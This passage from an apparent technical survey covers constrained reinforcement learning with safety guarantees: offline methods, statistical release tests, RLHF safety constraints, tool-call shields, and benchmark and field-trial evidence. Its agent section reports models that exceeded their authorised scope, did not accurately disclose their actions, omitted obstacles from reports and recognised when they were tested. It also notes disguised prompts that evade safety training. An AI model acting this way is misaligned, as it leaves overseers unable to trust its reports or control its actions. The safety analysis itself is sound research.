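| PEX | 5 | 5 |
| JSRL | 6 | 6 |

Marvel's one failure was on a driving task where the offline policy had been safe. After 100 updates, which took 300 runs, the policy's cost had risen from 17 to 60, three times the limit. It fell to 19.2 by the end.

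These counts probably understate the violations, because they come from only two points in training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may spike early in fine-tuning. They also found that Marvel's corrected critics were too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which they consider useful because overestimating rewards encourages exploration. Such exploration is reasonable in a simulator, but in a hospital it would mean trying unfamiliar doses on patients because a critic overestimates the benefit. Marvel doesn't guarantee safety during learning, and its training took 1,500 to 12,000 runs per task.

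### Testing each new version before release

An operator can change the whole policy without unsafe trials by testing each new version on runs of the old one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a method called Dejavu that trains candidates in a simulator while a safe baseline policy runs in the real environment. It then uses importance sampling to estimate each candidate's cost from the baseline's runs. A candidate replaces the baseline only if an upper bound on its cost is within the limit.

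Unlike the Seldonian tests, which fix the amount of data in advance, Dejavu can check the bound as each batch of runs arrives and stop as soon as the candidate passes. The method works like a series of bets that the cost will be low. Let *Y_n* be the cost of run *n*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *m* be the limit on the same scale. The bettor starts with a capital of *K*₀ = 1, which changes after each run by

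$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + f_n\,(m - Y_n)\big),$$

where *f_n* is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If the true average cost is above *m*, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The candidate passes when the capital reaches that level.

With *m* = 0.10, α = 0.05 and the largest bet Dejavu allows, a harmless run increases the capital by 5.6% and a run with the maximum cost halves it. If the candidate's own runs were available, the candidate would pass after 56 harmless runs in a row. With importance weights of up to 10, the weighted costs must be divided by 10 to stay between 0 and 1, and passing takes at least 595 runs.

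Dejavu also limits the total chance of error over any number of updates. It divides a total error probability of α = 0.075 among successive tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, its test's share goes to the next test, so frequent successes do not make later tests much stricter. The experiments allow another 0.025 for the possibility that the initial policy is unsafe. The chance that any released policy ever exceeds the limit is then at most 10%, whereas a year of monthly tests at δ = 0.05 allowed up to 60%.

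Dejavu caps the importance weights, which can make an upper bound on cost too low, so the guarantee assumes that the weights never reach the cap. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking this assumption with the average capped weight, which should be 1 at every step. They also keep candidates close to the baseline to make large weights unlikely. The candidate must also be independent of the runs used to test it. A policy trained offline on separate records would meet this condition, so the method does not require a simulator.

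Tangri and Calliess repeated their experiments 20 times on each of three simulated tasks, using a second, deliberately inaccurate simulator for training. Dejavu kept within its permitted error rate on all three. An algorithm that updated its policy directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the cost limit. The older procedure from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* was safe but hardly improved its policy. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 10% limit on errors, because even if all 20 were safe, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 14%.

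Dejavu's main weakness is the amount of data it needs. The experiments allowed up to ten million real steps on two of the tasks. In a hospital where each step lasts a minute, that is about 19 years of patient time, although many patients can be treated at once. The baseline collects this data during normal operation, so waiting for it adds no new risk.

### Preparing for changed conditions

Dejavu assumes that the real environment stays the same. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) instead prepare an agent for an environment that behaves differently. The agent first trains in a controlled setting where violations do no harm, such as a simulator. Earlier transfer methods were safe only if the aspects of the environment that matter for safety did not change.

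*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, 2024) describes an earlier version, in which a "guide" agent learns to stay safe despite disturbances to its actions, then teaches a "student" agent in the new environment. For the braking car in the section on safe regions, a disturbance might reduce the braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the guide would learn to start braking 12.5 m from the wall instead of 10 m, which would also keep the student safe on a wet road.

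Zubia and colleagues prove that the transfer is safe under an assumption they describe as mild, and their agents stayed safe in the changed environments they tested. But disturbing an agent's actions can imitate only some kinds of change. For example, weakening a car's braking command has the same effect as weaker brakes, but no change to the car's commands can imitate a pedestrian stepping into the road.

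According to Tangri and Calliess, *SPiDR* (2025) instead trains on many versions of the simulated environment and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the versions' predictions disagree. Its guarantee applies only if the real environment falls within the assumed range of variation. In their experiments, SPiDR stayed safe without training on any real data, but it earned less reward than Dejavu, and they had to tune its penalty separately for each real environment.

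## Constraints on language models and agents built on them

The CMDP also fits a language model. The state is the user's prompt *x*, the action is the model's whole response *y*, and a run lasts one step. The recorded data are people's judgements of earlier responses. Testing is easier than in a hospital, because a developer can have a new model answer thousands of recorded prompts without anyone acting on the answers. Since these answers come from the new policy itself, the developer needs no importance weights. But no instrument measures the harm in a text, so a second network usually has to predict it, and any guarantee then applies to those predictions.

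### Predicted harm as the cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common way to train chat models on people's preferences. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

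A reward model *R* learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model *C* learns from the harm rankings and labels by minimising, for each pair,

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here *y*₁ is the more harmful of the two responses, and *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

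The language model then learns to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

so the budget is −*d*. Dai and colleagues started from a stricter constraint, a cost of at most zero for every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for all responses. They used the Lagrangian method for three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and report that human evaluators found the result considerably more helpful and less harmful.

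A limit on the average is weaker here than in the dosing example. Minutes of low blood pressure are never negative, so a limit on their mean also limits how often very bad runs occur. Predicted harm can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose harmless responses score −10 and harmful ones score 5. With *d* = 0, two-thirds of all responses could be harmful. With *d* = 5 the share falls to a third, and with *d* = 9 to about 7%. A developer can avoid this by counting each response as 1 if its predicted harm is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of responses predicted to be harmful.

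The cost also reflects how people rank responses, not how much harm they would do. Instructions for a weapon might have a cost of 15 and an insult a cost of 5, although the weapon could do far more harm. If one response in 1,000 changed from a refusal at −10 to weapon instructions at 15, the average cost would rise by only 0.025.

### A safety test on predicted harm

Chittepu and colleagues add a Seldonian test to this approach and call the result HC-RLHF. It trains the model on one set of prompts to maximise reward while keeping a pessimistic cost, *C̄* + *KS*, at or below a limit τ. Here *C̄* and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted costs of its responses. The trained model then answers *m* held-out prompts, the safety set, and passes if the *t*-test's upper bound on its average predicted cost, *U*, is at most τ:

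$$U = \bar C + \frac{t\,S}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

(The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0, which is the same only if τ = 0.)

Training is much more pessimistic than the final test requires. In standard deviations, *K* is four times the *t*-test's margin for one training batch plus twice its margin for the safety set. With δ = 0.1, a batch of 128 responses and 4,000 safety prompts, *K* is about 0.50, while the final test's margin is about 0.02. If the standard deviation is 6 and τ = 0, the training target is an average cost of −3, although −0.12 would be enough to pass.

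In their main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure on the language model Qwen2-1.5B 30 times, each time with a resampled training set of 1,000 prompts. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. But none of the candidates was an unsafe model that the test needed to reject, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the pessimistic training worked.

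Another experiment used Llama 3.2-3B with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. HC-RLHF kept average cost within all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Safe RLHF met only the first three. Each result comes from a single trial.

The researchers also used GPT-4o mini, a separate language model, to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. This comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on the cost model that guided the training.

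### Errors that the test cannot detect

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings and omits the terms that use the safe and harmful labels. Rankings determine only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, but a model with an average cost of −3 would then average 7 and exceed the limit of zero. The limit therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. A developer could tie it to one by having people label a sample of responses and choosing the limit τ based on those labels.

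A more general problem is that the same cost model guides the training and scores the test. Testing on new prompts can show whether the language model has merely adapted to its training prompts, but not whether its responses are harmful in ways the cost model misses. Chittepu and colleagues note that training against a learned reward can keep raising the predicted reward while the actual quality of the responses falls; a learned cost can fail in the same way.

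Suppose 20% of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model misses one in 20 of those. If training removes every response that the cost model flags, about 1.2% of the remaining responses are harmful, but a test that uses the same cost model would find none. Human labels on the new model's responses would give independent evidence. If people found no harm in 300 randomly chosen responses, the exact binomial upper bound on the harmful rate would be about 1% at 95% confidence.

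The test also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety-trained models remain vulnerable to prompts that disguise a harmful purpose with indirect or deceptive wording. If a disguise that works appears in one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no example of it, but a user who discovers it can send it every time.

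In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training data. This helps against known attacks but does not bound the success rate of others, because these prompts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try.

Even without attackers, a model trained with one overall measure of safety can look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm, as Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cat-DPO*. For example, if a model responds harmfully to 20% of prompts in a category that makes up 5% of the total, and to 0.1% of all others, its overall rate of harmful responses is only 1.1%. Cat-DPO gives each category its own constraint and safety margin.

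Testing each category separately takes much more data. If a model gives no harmful responses to 4,000 prompts, the 90% upper bound on its overall rate is about 0.06%. If the developer divides the prompts equally among 14 categories and wants all 14 bounds to hold at once, each bound is about 1.7%.

### Training directly on recorded preferences

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF generate new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, so it is offline in the same sense as the methods in earlier sections. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adds a safety constraint to DPO but still needs separate reward and cost models to prepare the data. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needs only a label *s* for each recorded response, with *s* = 1 if the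 response is harmful and *s* = 0 if not.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive SafeDPO's loss as a special case of a broader family. They start from the reward *r* − *Cs*, where *C* is now a fixed penalty for a harmful response, and from a reference model π_ref that the new model should stay close to. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-C\,s(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

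where β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a harmless or a harmful response, with β = 1 and *C* = 5. If both are equally helpful, the probability of the harmful one falls to 0.7%. If the harmful response has a reward higher by 3, its probability is 12%. As *C* grows, the probability approaches zero in both cases. Under mild assumptions, the result then matches the strict constraint that Safe RLHF gave up, under which no response may be harmful.

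A very large *C* makes training unstable, so BSO changes the data instead. If the more helpful response in a pair is harmful and the other is not, it swaps them, so that the harmless one becomes the preferred response. If both are harmful, it removes the pair. SafeDPO makes the same swap. For each remaining pair with preferred response *y_w* and rejected response *y_l*, SafeDPO's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - C(s_l - s_w)\big), \qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}.$$

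The quantity *u* measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. When only the rejected response is harmful, *C* keeps the training pressure high for longer. At *u* = 3, the pressure is 5% of its maximum with *C* = 0 and 88% with *C* = 5.

After the swap, the harmless response is preferred in every such pair, so the loss keeps falling as *u* grows, whatever the value of *C*. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' statement that their extra setting can improve safety without changing the theoretical optimum. It also means that training has no natural stopping point on these pairs. *Suan* (2026) describes an alternative loss, identity preference optimisation, that limits the growth of *u* to reduce overfitting.

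Nguyen and colleagues remove pairs in which both responses are harmful, arguing that ranking them is uninformative because the best policy should give neither. However, removing a pair does nothing to make either response less likely. If every recorded response to a dangerous prompt is harmful, the model learns nothing from that prompt and has to generalise from others. The proof that BSO finds the best policy avoids this problem by assuming that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the comparisons. It also assumes that the network can represent the solution.

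Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 27,000 recorded comparisons. BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses. The researchers also varied *C* from 5 to 50 on the smaller model. The best value was 30, and results worsened from 40 upwards, although in theory a larger penalty enforces the constraint more strictly. An automatic cost model judged harmlessness, and it could have missed some harm.

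Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO reaches a measured safety close to 100% but gives more conservative responses. Neither method includes a safety test with a confidence parameter δ. A developer could add one by holding back some prompts and testing the finished model on them, as HC-RLHF does.

### Long tasks and recorded agent runs

An agent built on a language model also calls tools to run programs, edit files and send messages. The same kind of preference training works on whole runs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents by having a model attempt each task several times, scoring the attempts, and pairing each of the two best with each of the two worst. This gives up to four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in total. The method has no safety constraint. If the score measures only the final result, the agent would be trained to imitate runs that succeeded by exceeding their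 permissions. Labelling each run for harm would allow the swap that SafeDPO uses, but someone would have to inspect every tool call.

Agents are also harder to test than chat models, because an agent's tool calls determine what it sees next, whereas a chat model's response does not affect the next recorded prompt. The record contains a website's or database's replies to earlier calls, but not to calls that no agent made. Importance sampling is unworkable for long runs. In a run of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), a new model that makes no token more than 1% likelier than before can still have a weight of about 10⁴³. A developer therefore has to run the agent in an artificial environment and assume that environment resembles the real one.

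Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each tool call has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, a task with 200 calls has an 18% chance of at least one violation. The chance is higher if early mistakes lead the agent into situations its training data doesn't cover.

### Rules that check each tool call

A program placed between the agent and its tools can enforce a constraint at every step, as a shield does. Before each tool call runs, the program checks the tool's name and inputs against written rules. For an agent that cleans up a company's files, the rules might allow deletions only in one folder and web requests only to listed sites, and require a person's approval for any payment. If a call breaks a rule, the program blocks it and returns an error to the agent.

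Within its scope, this guarantee is stronger than one from a statistical test. It holds for every prompt, including a malicious one, and doesn't depend on a cost model or the coverage of the data. It requires that every action passes through the check and that the inputs to each call show what it will do. A tool that runs arbitrary scripts violates the second condition, because a script can delete files in ways that a rule about its text doesn't cover. Limiting the permissions of the account that runs the script is safer. Such rules also can't be used to determine whether advice in a chat is harmful.

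Checking one call at a time is not enough when harm arises from a sequence. Reading a customer's record may be permitted, and so may sending an email, but doing both can leak the record. The water-tank shield dealt with a similar problem by forbidding the agent to open the valve once the water reached a level well below the top. The corresponding rule here is to block all outgoing messages once the agent has read a confidential record. This also blocks harmless messages, because the program cannot reliably detect whether a message contains the confidential data in another form.

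Instructions in a prompt do not enforce constraints. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), OpenAI suggests telling that model to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. The model may comply, but the instruction cannot block the action if it doesn't.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the company's own test of whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The announcement does not give the number of cases, which an operator would need to put an upper bound on the true rate.

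A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done.

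OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access is a very coarse shield, because it removes a whole class of actions instead of judging each one.

The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. According to OpenAI, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A statistical test relies on the agent behaving the same way in use as it did during the test, and an agent that can tell the two apart may behave differently. A program that blocks forbidden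 calls does not rely on this.

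## What benchmarks and field trials show

Most of the test results in earlier sections come from DSRL, a public benchmark whose tasks all run in simulators. Trials on real equipment are much rarer, and medical studies mostly rely on past records.

### The DSRL benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues created DSRL, which has 38 tasks, because the standard datasets for offline learning had no safety constraints (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the usual budgets.

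| Tasks | Number of tasks | Recorded runs | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium: reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle while avoiding hazards | 16 | 40,310 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: move a robot forward within a speed limit | 5 | 11,399 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: run or circle with a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive: drive on easy, medium or hard roads in light, average or dense traffic | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

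Liu and colleagues made the recordings by training agents by trial and error in the same simulators. They used several safe learning algorithms with different cost limits, then pooled the runs and removed many near-duplicates so that the data would cover a wide range of rewards and costs. Hospital records would look very different, because doctors do not deliberately try both careful and reckless treatments. DSRL probably gives a learner better coverage than most real records would, including many violations from which it can learn where danger begins.

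The benchmark reports a policy's average total cost as a multiple of the budget:

$$\text{normalised cost} = \frac{J_c(\pi)}{b}.$$

A small constant added to both parts avoids division by zero when the budget is zero. Normalised reward is usually 0 for the lowest total reward in the data and 1 for the highest. In the standard protocol, researchers train each method with three budgets and three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. They then run each policy 20 times, so each published figure averages 180 runs.

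A method counts as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is below 1. This allows some clear violations. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, a policy that ignored the budget and always had a cost of 17 would average 0.99 and count as safe, although it exceeds the strictest budget by 70%.

Twenty runs are also too few to judge a policy whose average cost is close to the budget. Suppose the true average cost is 22, the budget is 20 and the standard deviation between runs is 30. The average of 20 runs would fall within the budget about 38% of the time.

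The budgets are fairly generous. In a run of 1,000 steps, a budget of 80 lets a robot break its speed limit in 8% of the steps. Chemingui and colleagues point out that industrial and energy systems often need much smaller budgets, which most earlier offline methods cannot handle.

The tests also run in the simulators that produced the data, so the environment behaves exactly as it did during recording, and the simulator calculates every cost correctly. A good score is therefore evidence that a method can cope with the shift caused by its own new actions, but not that it can cope with a wet road, a new drug supplier or a mislabelled record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three simulators are a narrow base and ask other researchers to contribute real-world data.

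In one experiment, training on fewer recorded runs raised most methods' costs, though CDT's results changed little. In another, some high-cost runs were relabelled as low-cost and given higher recorded rewards. This sharply reduced CPQ's reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and increased its cost. Medical records could mislead a learner in the same way if staff failed to note some episodes of low blood pressure.

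The original paper reports results for 23 representative tasks. The following table includes BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a Lagrangian penalty on cost to offline methods that stay close to the recorded actions.

| Method | Tasks with average cost within budget (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Cloning only the safe runs (BC-Safe) | 19 |
| CDT | 13 |
| CPQ | 11 |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 |
| BEAR-Lag | 7 |
| COptiDICE | 7 |
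| Cloning all runs | 6 |

The methods that rely on critics far exceeded the cost budget on some tasks and were extremely cautious on others. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the budget on one button-pressing task, while on the driving tasks it had almost no cost and a reward slightly below zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the cost critic.

### The comparison in the PLS paper

Wachi and colleagues compared PLS, their method for adjusting a policy's targets after release, with six offline methods on nine DSRL tasks. They used a single budget of 20 and repeated each experiment five times. One of the six methods, CCAC, trains a policy that can adapt to different budgets.

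| Method | Tasks within budget (of 9) | Highest cost on any task, as a multiple of the budget | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 27.0 | 0.78 |
| BEAR-Lag | 3 | 12.4 | 0.38 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 6.6 | 0.45 |
| CCAC | 4 | 7.6 | 0.56 |
| CDT | 7 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| CPQ | 8 | 3.1 | 0.00 |
| PLS | 9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

Each of the six offline methods exceeded the budget on at least one task. BCQ-Lag had the highest average reward, but on HalfCheetah, the running robot with a speed limit, its total cost in a 1,000-step run was 540, or 27 times the budget.

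CPQ stayed within budget on eight tasks, mostly by achieving very little. On five of the eight, its normalised reward was 0.01 or lower. On the four-legged robot's speed task it was −1.01, far worse than the worst recorded run. Car-Circle, where a car drives in circles, was the only task on which CPQ combined a low cost with a good reward (0.70). A count of safe tasks therefore has to be read alongside reward, because a robot can usually keep to a speed limit by standing still.

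PLS was the only method within budget on all nine tasks, and this remained true when the researchers raised the budget to 40. However, the comparison is unequal because PLS chose its targets using test runs in the simulator, while the other methods got no feedback after training.

CDT is the most informative comparison because PLS differs from it only in how the operator sets the targets. CDT was already within budget on seven tasks. The test runs allowed PLS to bring the other two within budget, reducing the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the budget on Ant-Circle and from 1.12 to 0.90 on Drone-Circle. They also raised the reward on some tasks where CDT had been too cautious, such as Hopper (from 0.68 to 0.83).

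This is good evidence that a modest number of supervised runs can improve an offline policy, but not that PLS learns more safely from the records themselves. To separate these effects, the researchers could have given every method the same number of test runs to adjust its own settings, such as the budget used in training.

The averages may also hide individual failures. On the four-legged robot's speed task, PLS had an average cost of 0.82 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across five repetitions, so one of the five could easily have exceeded the budget.

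### The same methods in other comparisons

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same methods on 12 DSRL tasks in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*. Their study is independent of PLS but not neutral, because it introduces a competing method, Safe-DQL, which uses a diffusion model to stay close to the recorded actions and penalises any action whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold.

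Three of the tasks also appear in the PLS comparison and in the original DSRL results. The table below gives some of the costs on two of them, as multiples of the budget.

| Task and method | Liu and colleagues | Wachi and colleagues | Kushwaha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run, CDT | 0.91 | 0.90 | 4.90 |
| Ant-Run, BCQ-Lag | 5.11 | 5.52 | 0.74 |
| Car-Circle, CDT | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
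| Car-Circle, CPQ | 0.33 | 0.01 | 4.48 |
| Car-Circle, COptiDICE | 3.14 | 1.85 | 7.73 |

On Ant-Run, CDT was safe and BCQ-Lag unsafe in the two earlier papers, but the newest paper reports the reverse. Kushwaha and colleagues state only the normalised limit of 1, so their budgets may have differed. A stricter budget could explain why all the Car-Circle figures are higher. It less easily explains why CDT's figure on Ant-Run is five times as high while BCQ-Lag's has fallen to about a seventh. Differences in software versions, settings or random seeds may be responsible.

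Agreement between papers may not be independent evidence. Brahmanage and Kumar report results for all 38 DSRL tasks. On the 15 tasks that appear in both their main table and the original DSRL table, CDT's average rewards and costs match exactly, which suggests that they reused the earlier figures. Their CCAC results differ from those in Wachi and colleagues' PLS comparison, where CCAC exceeded the budget on Ant-Circle, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Brahmanage and Kumar's results, which average over three budgets, CCAC met the budget on all three tasks.

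In all three comparisons, the new method stayed within budget on every task (nine for PLS, 12 for Safe-DQL and 38 for Brahmanage and Kumar's BCRL). Researchers usually know their own method best and can adjust it until it works on the benchmark, but they often run competing methods with default settings. Wachi and colleagues, for example, used the default settings from DSRL's companion library for most of the competitors. A new method will therefore probably do somewhat worse on a task its developers have never seen.

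Cloning only the safe runs has met the budget fairly consistently, on about 80% of tasks. It did so on 19 of 23 tasks in the original DSRL paper, 10 of 12 in Kushwaha and colleagues' tests and 12 of 15 in the study of certified curation, although the tasks overlap and the budgets vary. The PLS comparison did not include this simple method. The method's main disadvantage is a lower reward, which averaged 0.27 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the DSRL paper, compared with 0.48 for CDT.

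### A trial in a working data centre

Data centre cooling suits offline learning because operators already record temperatures and control settings, and they cannot let an agent experiment freely in a server room. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that cooling typically accounts for 30–40% of a data centre's energy use. They add on their project page that server loads change often, creating complex temperature patterns.

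Zhan and colleagues tested their method in a real-world testbed and ran 2,000 hours of short and long experiments in a commercial data centre. They report that it reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14–21% without violating any safety or operational constraint. If cooling took the typical share of energy, this would cut the building's total energy use by about 4–8%.

The trial is much stronger evidence about real use than a benchmark score, because the policy faced real sensors, real equipment and whatever load changes occurred. It also had to meet its constraints without a simulator that behaved exactly like its training data.

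The trial recorded no violations in 2,000 hours, but the true violation rate could still be meaningful. If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound is about 0.0015 per hour, or 13 per year. The constant rate is doubtful, because violations are more likely during a heatwave or an equipment failure. Two thousand hours is less than 12 weeks of continuous operation, so a trial of that length may include no such event.

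If conventional controls take over whenever a room becomes too warm, the absence of violations is evidence that the policy and the backup are safe together. That may be enough for an operator, but it would not justify removing the backup or using the policy in a building without one. An operator would also want to know how often the backup intervened, because frequent interventions would mean that the policy regularly came close to a violation.

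The energy savings are similarly hard to compare with those of other methods. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a trial at Google's data centres that cut cooling costs by 17.9% using model predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model of the system. That figure lies within the 14–21% range, but the buildings, existing controls and measure of success differed. The paper also notes that researchers criticised an earlier report of a 40% reduction at Google because it lacked peer review and could not be reproduced.

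Trials like this remain uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. Data centres are also a relatively safe place to start, because sensors can monitor temperatures continuously and engineers can often correct a rise before it causes damage. Success there is weaker evidence for a task such as drug dosing, where the harm may be irreversible and the recorded data may omit important information.

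### Tests built from past records

A test built from real records falls between a benchmark and a field trial. Its starting situations are realistic, but researchers have to calculate what would have happened after any action that differs from the record.

In the ship-navigation test by Brahmanage and Kumar, CCAC had the fewest close encounters with other vessels, but its ship averaged 21.4 m/s (about 42 knots), compared with 4.4 m/s for the human captains. The simulation allowed this speed even though cargo ships don't travel nearly that fast, so CCAC's low encounter rate is little evidence that it would be safe at sea. CCAC's failure to ever reach its destination was a warning, but a policy with a subtler fault could score well on every measure.

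In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They took their four constraints from international treatment guidelines published in 2021.

Zhang and Mi first trained a policy using a combination of CPQ and another offline method. It had the lowest violation rate of the methods they compared, but that rate was still 22.88%. They then added a filter that checks each action against the guidelines before carrying it out. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions and reduced the violation rate to 0.41%. (The paper calls this a 97.2% reduction, but its own figures give 98.2%.)

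The trained policy therefore relied heavily on its filter, which would change about one in five of its treatment choices. Even the best of the trained policies often broke written rules, which supports checking actions during use. Changing so many treatments would also lead to different patient states, so the 78.4% survival rate that Zhang and Mi report for the unfiltered policy may not apply to the filtered one.

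The low violation rate is also less surprising because the filter enforces the same guidelines that define a violation. The rate shows that the filter works as intended, but it isn't evidence that patients would come to less harm. That depends on whether the guidelines suit each patient and whether the replacement treatment is good.

The benchmark also cannot show whether more patients would survive. It has to estimate treatment effects from doctors' past choices, so hidden confounding can carry over into the simulation, and more simulated runs would not correct this.

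A hospital could learn more without risk to patients by having the policy recommend treatments from live readings while nobody acts on its recommendations. This would reveal missing measurements, patients unlike those in the recorded data, and how often the filter intervenes. Doctors could also review the recommendations they disagreed with. But the hospital would still observe only the results of the doctors' own treatments. It would need a supervised trial in which some patients receive the policy's treatments to find out whether those treatments are safer.

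## From a statistical guarantee to the risk of a deployment

A hospital about to start using a dosing policy wants to know how likely the next patient is to be harmed. Under certain assumptions, a safety certificate typically guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, harm occurs in at most a fraction ε of runs. The risk to the next patient depends on ε, δ and the chance that an assumption is false, which the certificate does not provide.

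### Adding up the risks

The next patient can come to harm although the certificate is correct, because it permits harm in a share ε of runs. The assumptions may also hold while an unlucky dataset makes the certificate false. Finally, an assumption may itself be false, and then the certificate provides no limit at all. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

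$$\Pr[\text{a policy is released and the next run has a violation}] \ \le\ \varepsilon + \delta + \Pr[\text{an assumption is false}].$$

With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and a 10% chance of a false assumption, the bound is 0.151. The chance of a false assumption accounts for about two-thirds of the bound, and ε for less than 1%. Collecting enough data to reduce ε to 0.0001 would lower the bound only to 0.1501, while halving the chance of a false assumption would lower it to 0.101.

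The bound is pessimistic, because it counts every run as a violation once something has gone wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that avoids this. If *X* is the harmful event and *A* means that the argument for safety is sound, then

$$\Pr[X] = \Pr[X\mid A]\,\Pr[A] + \Pr[X\mid \text{not } A]\,\Pr[\text{not } A].$$

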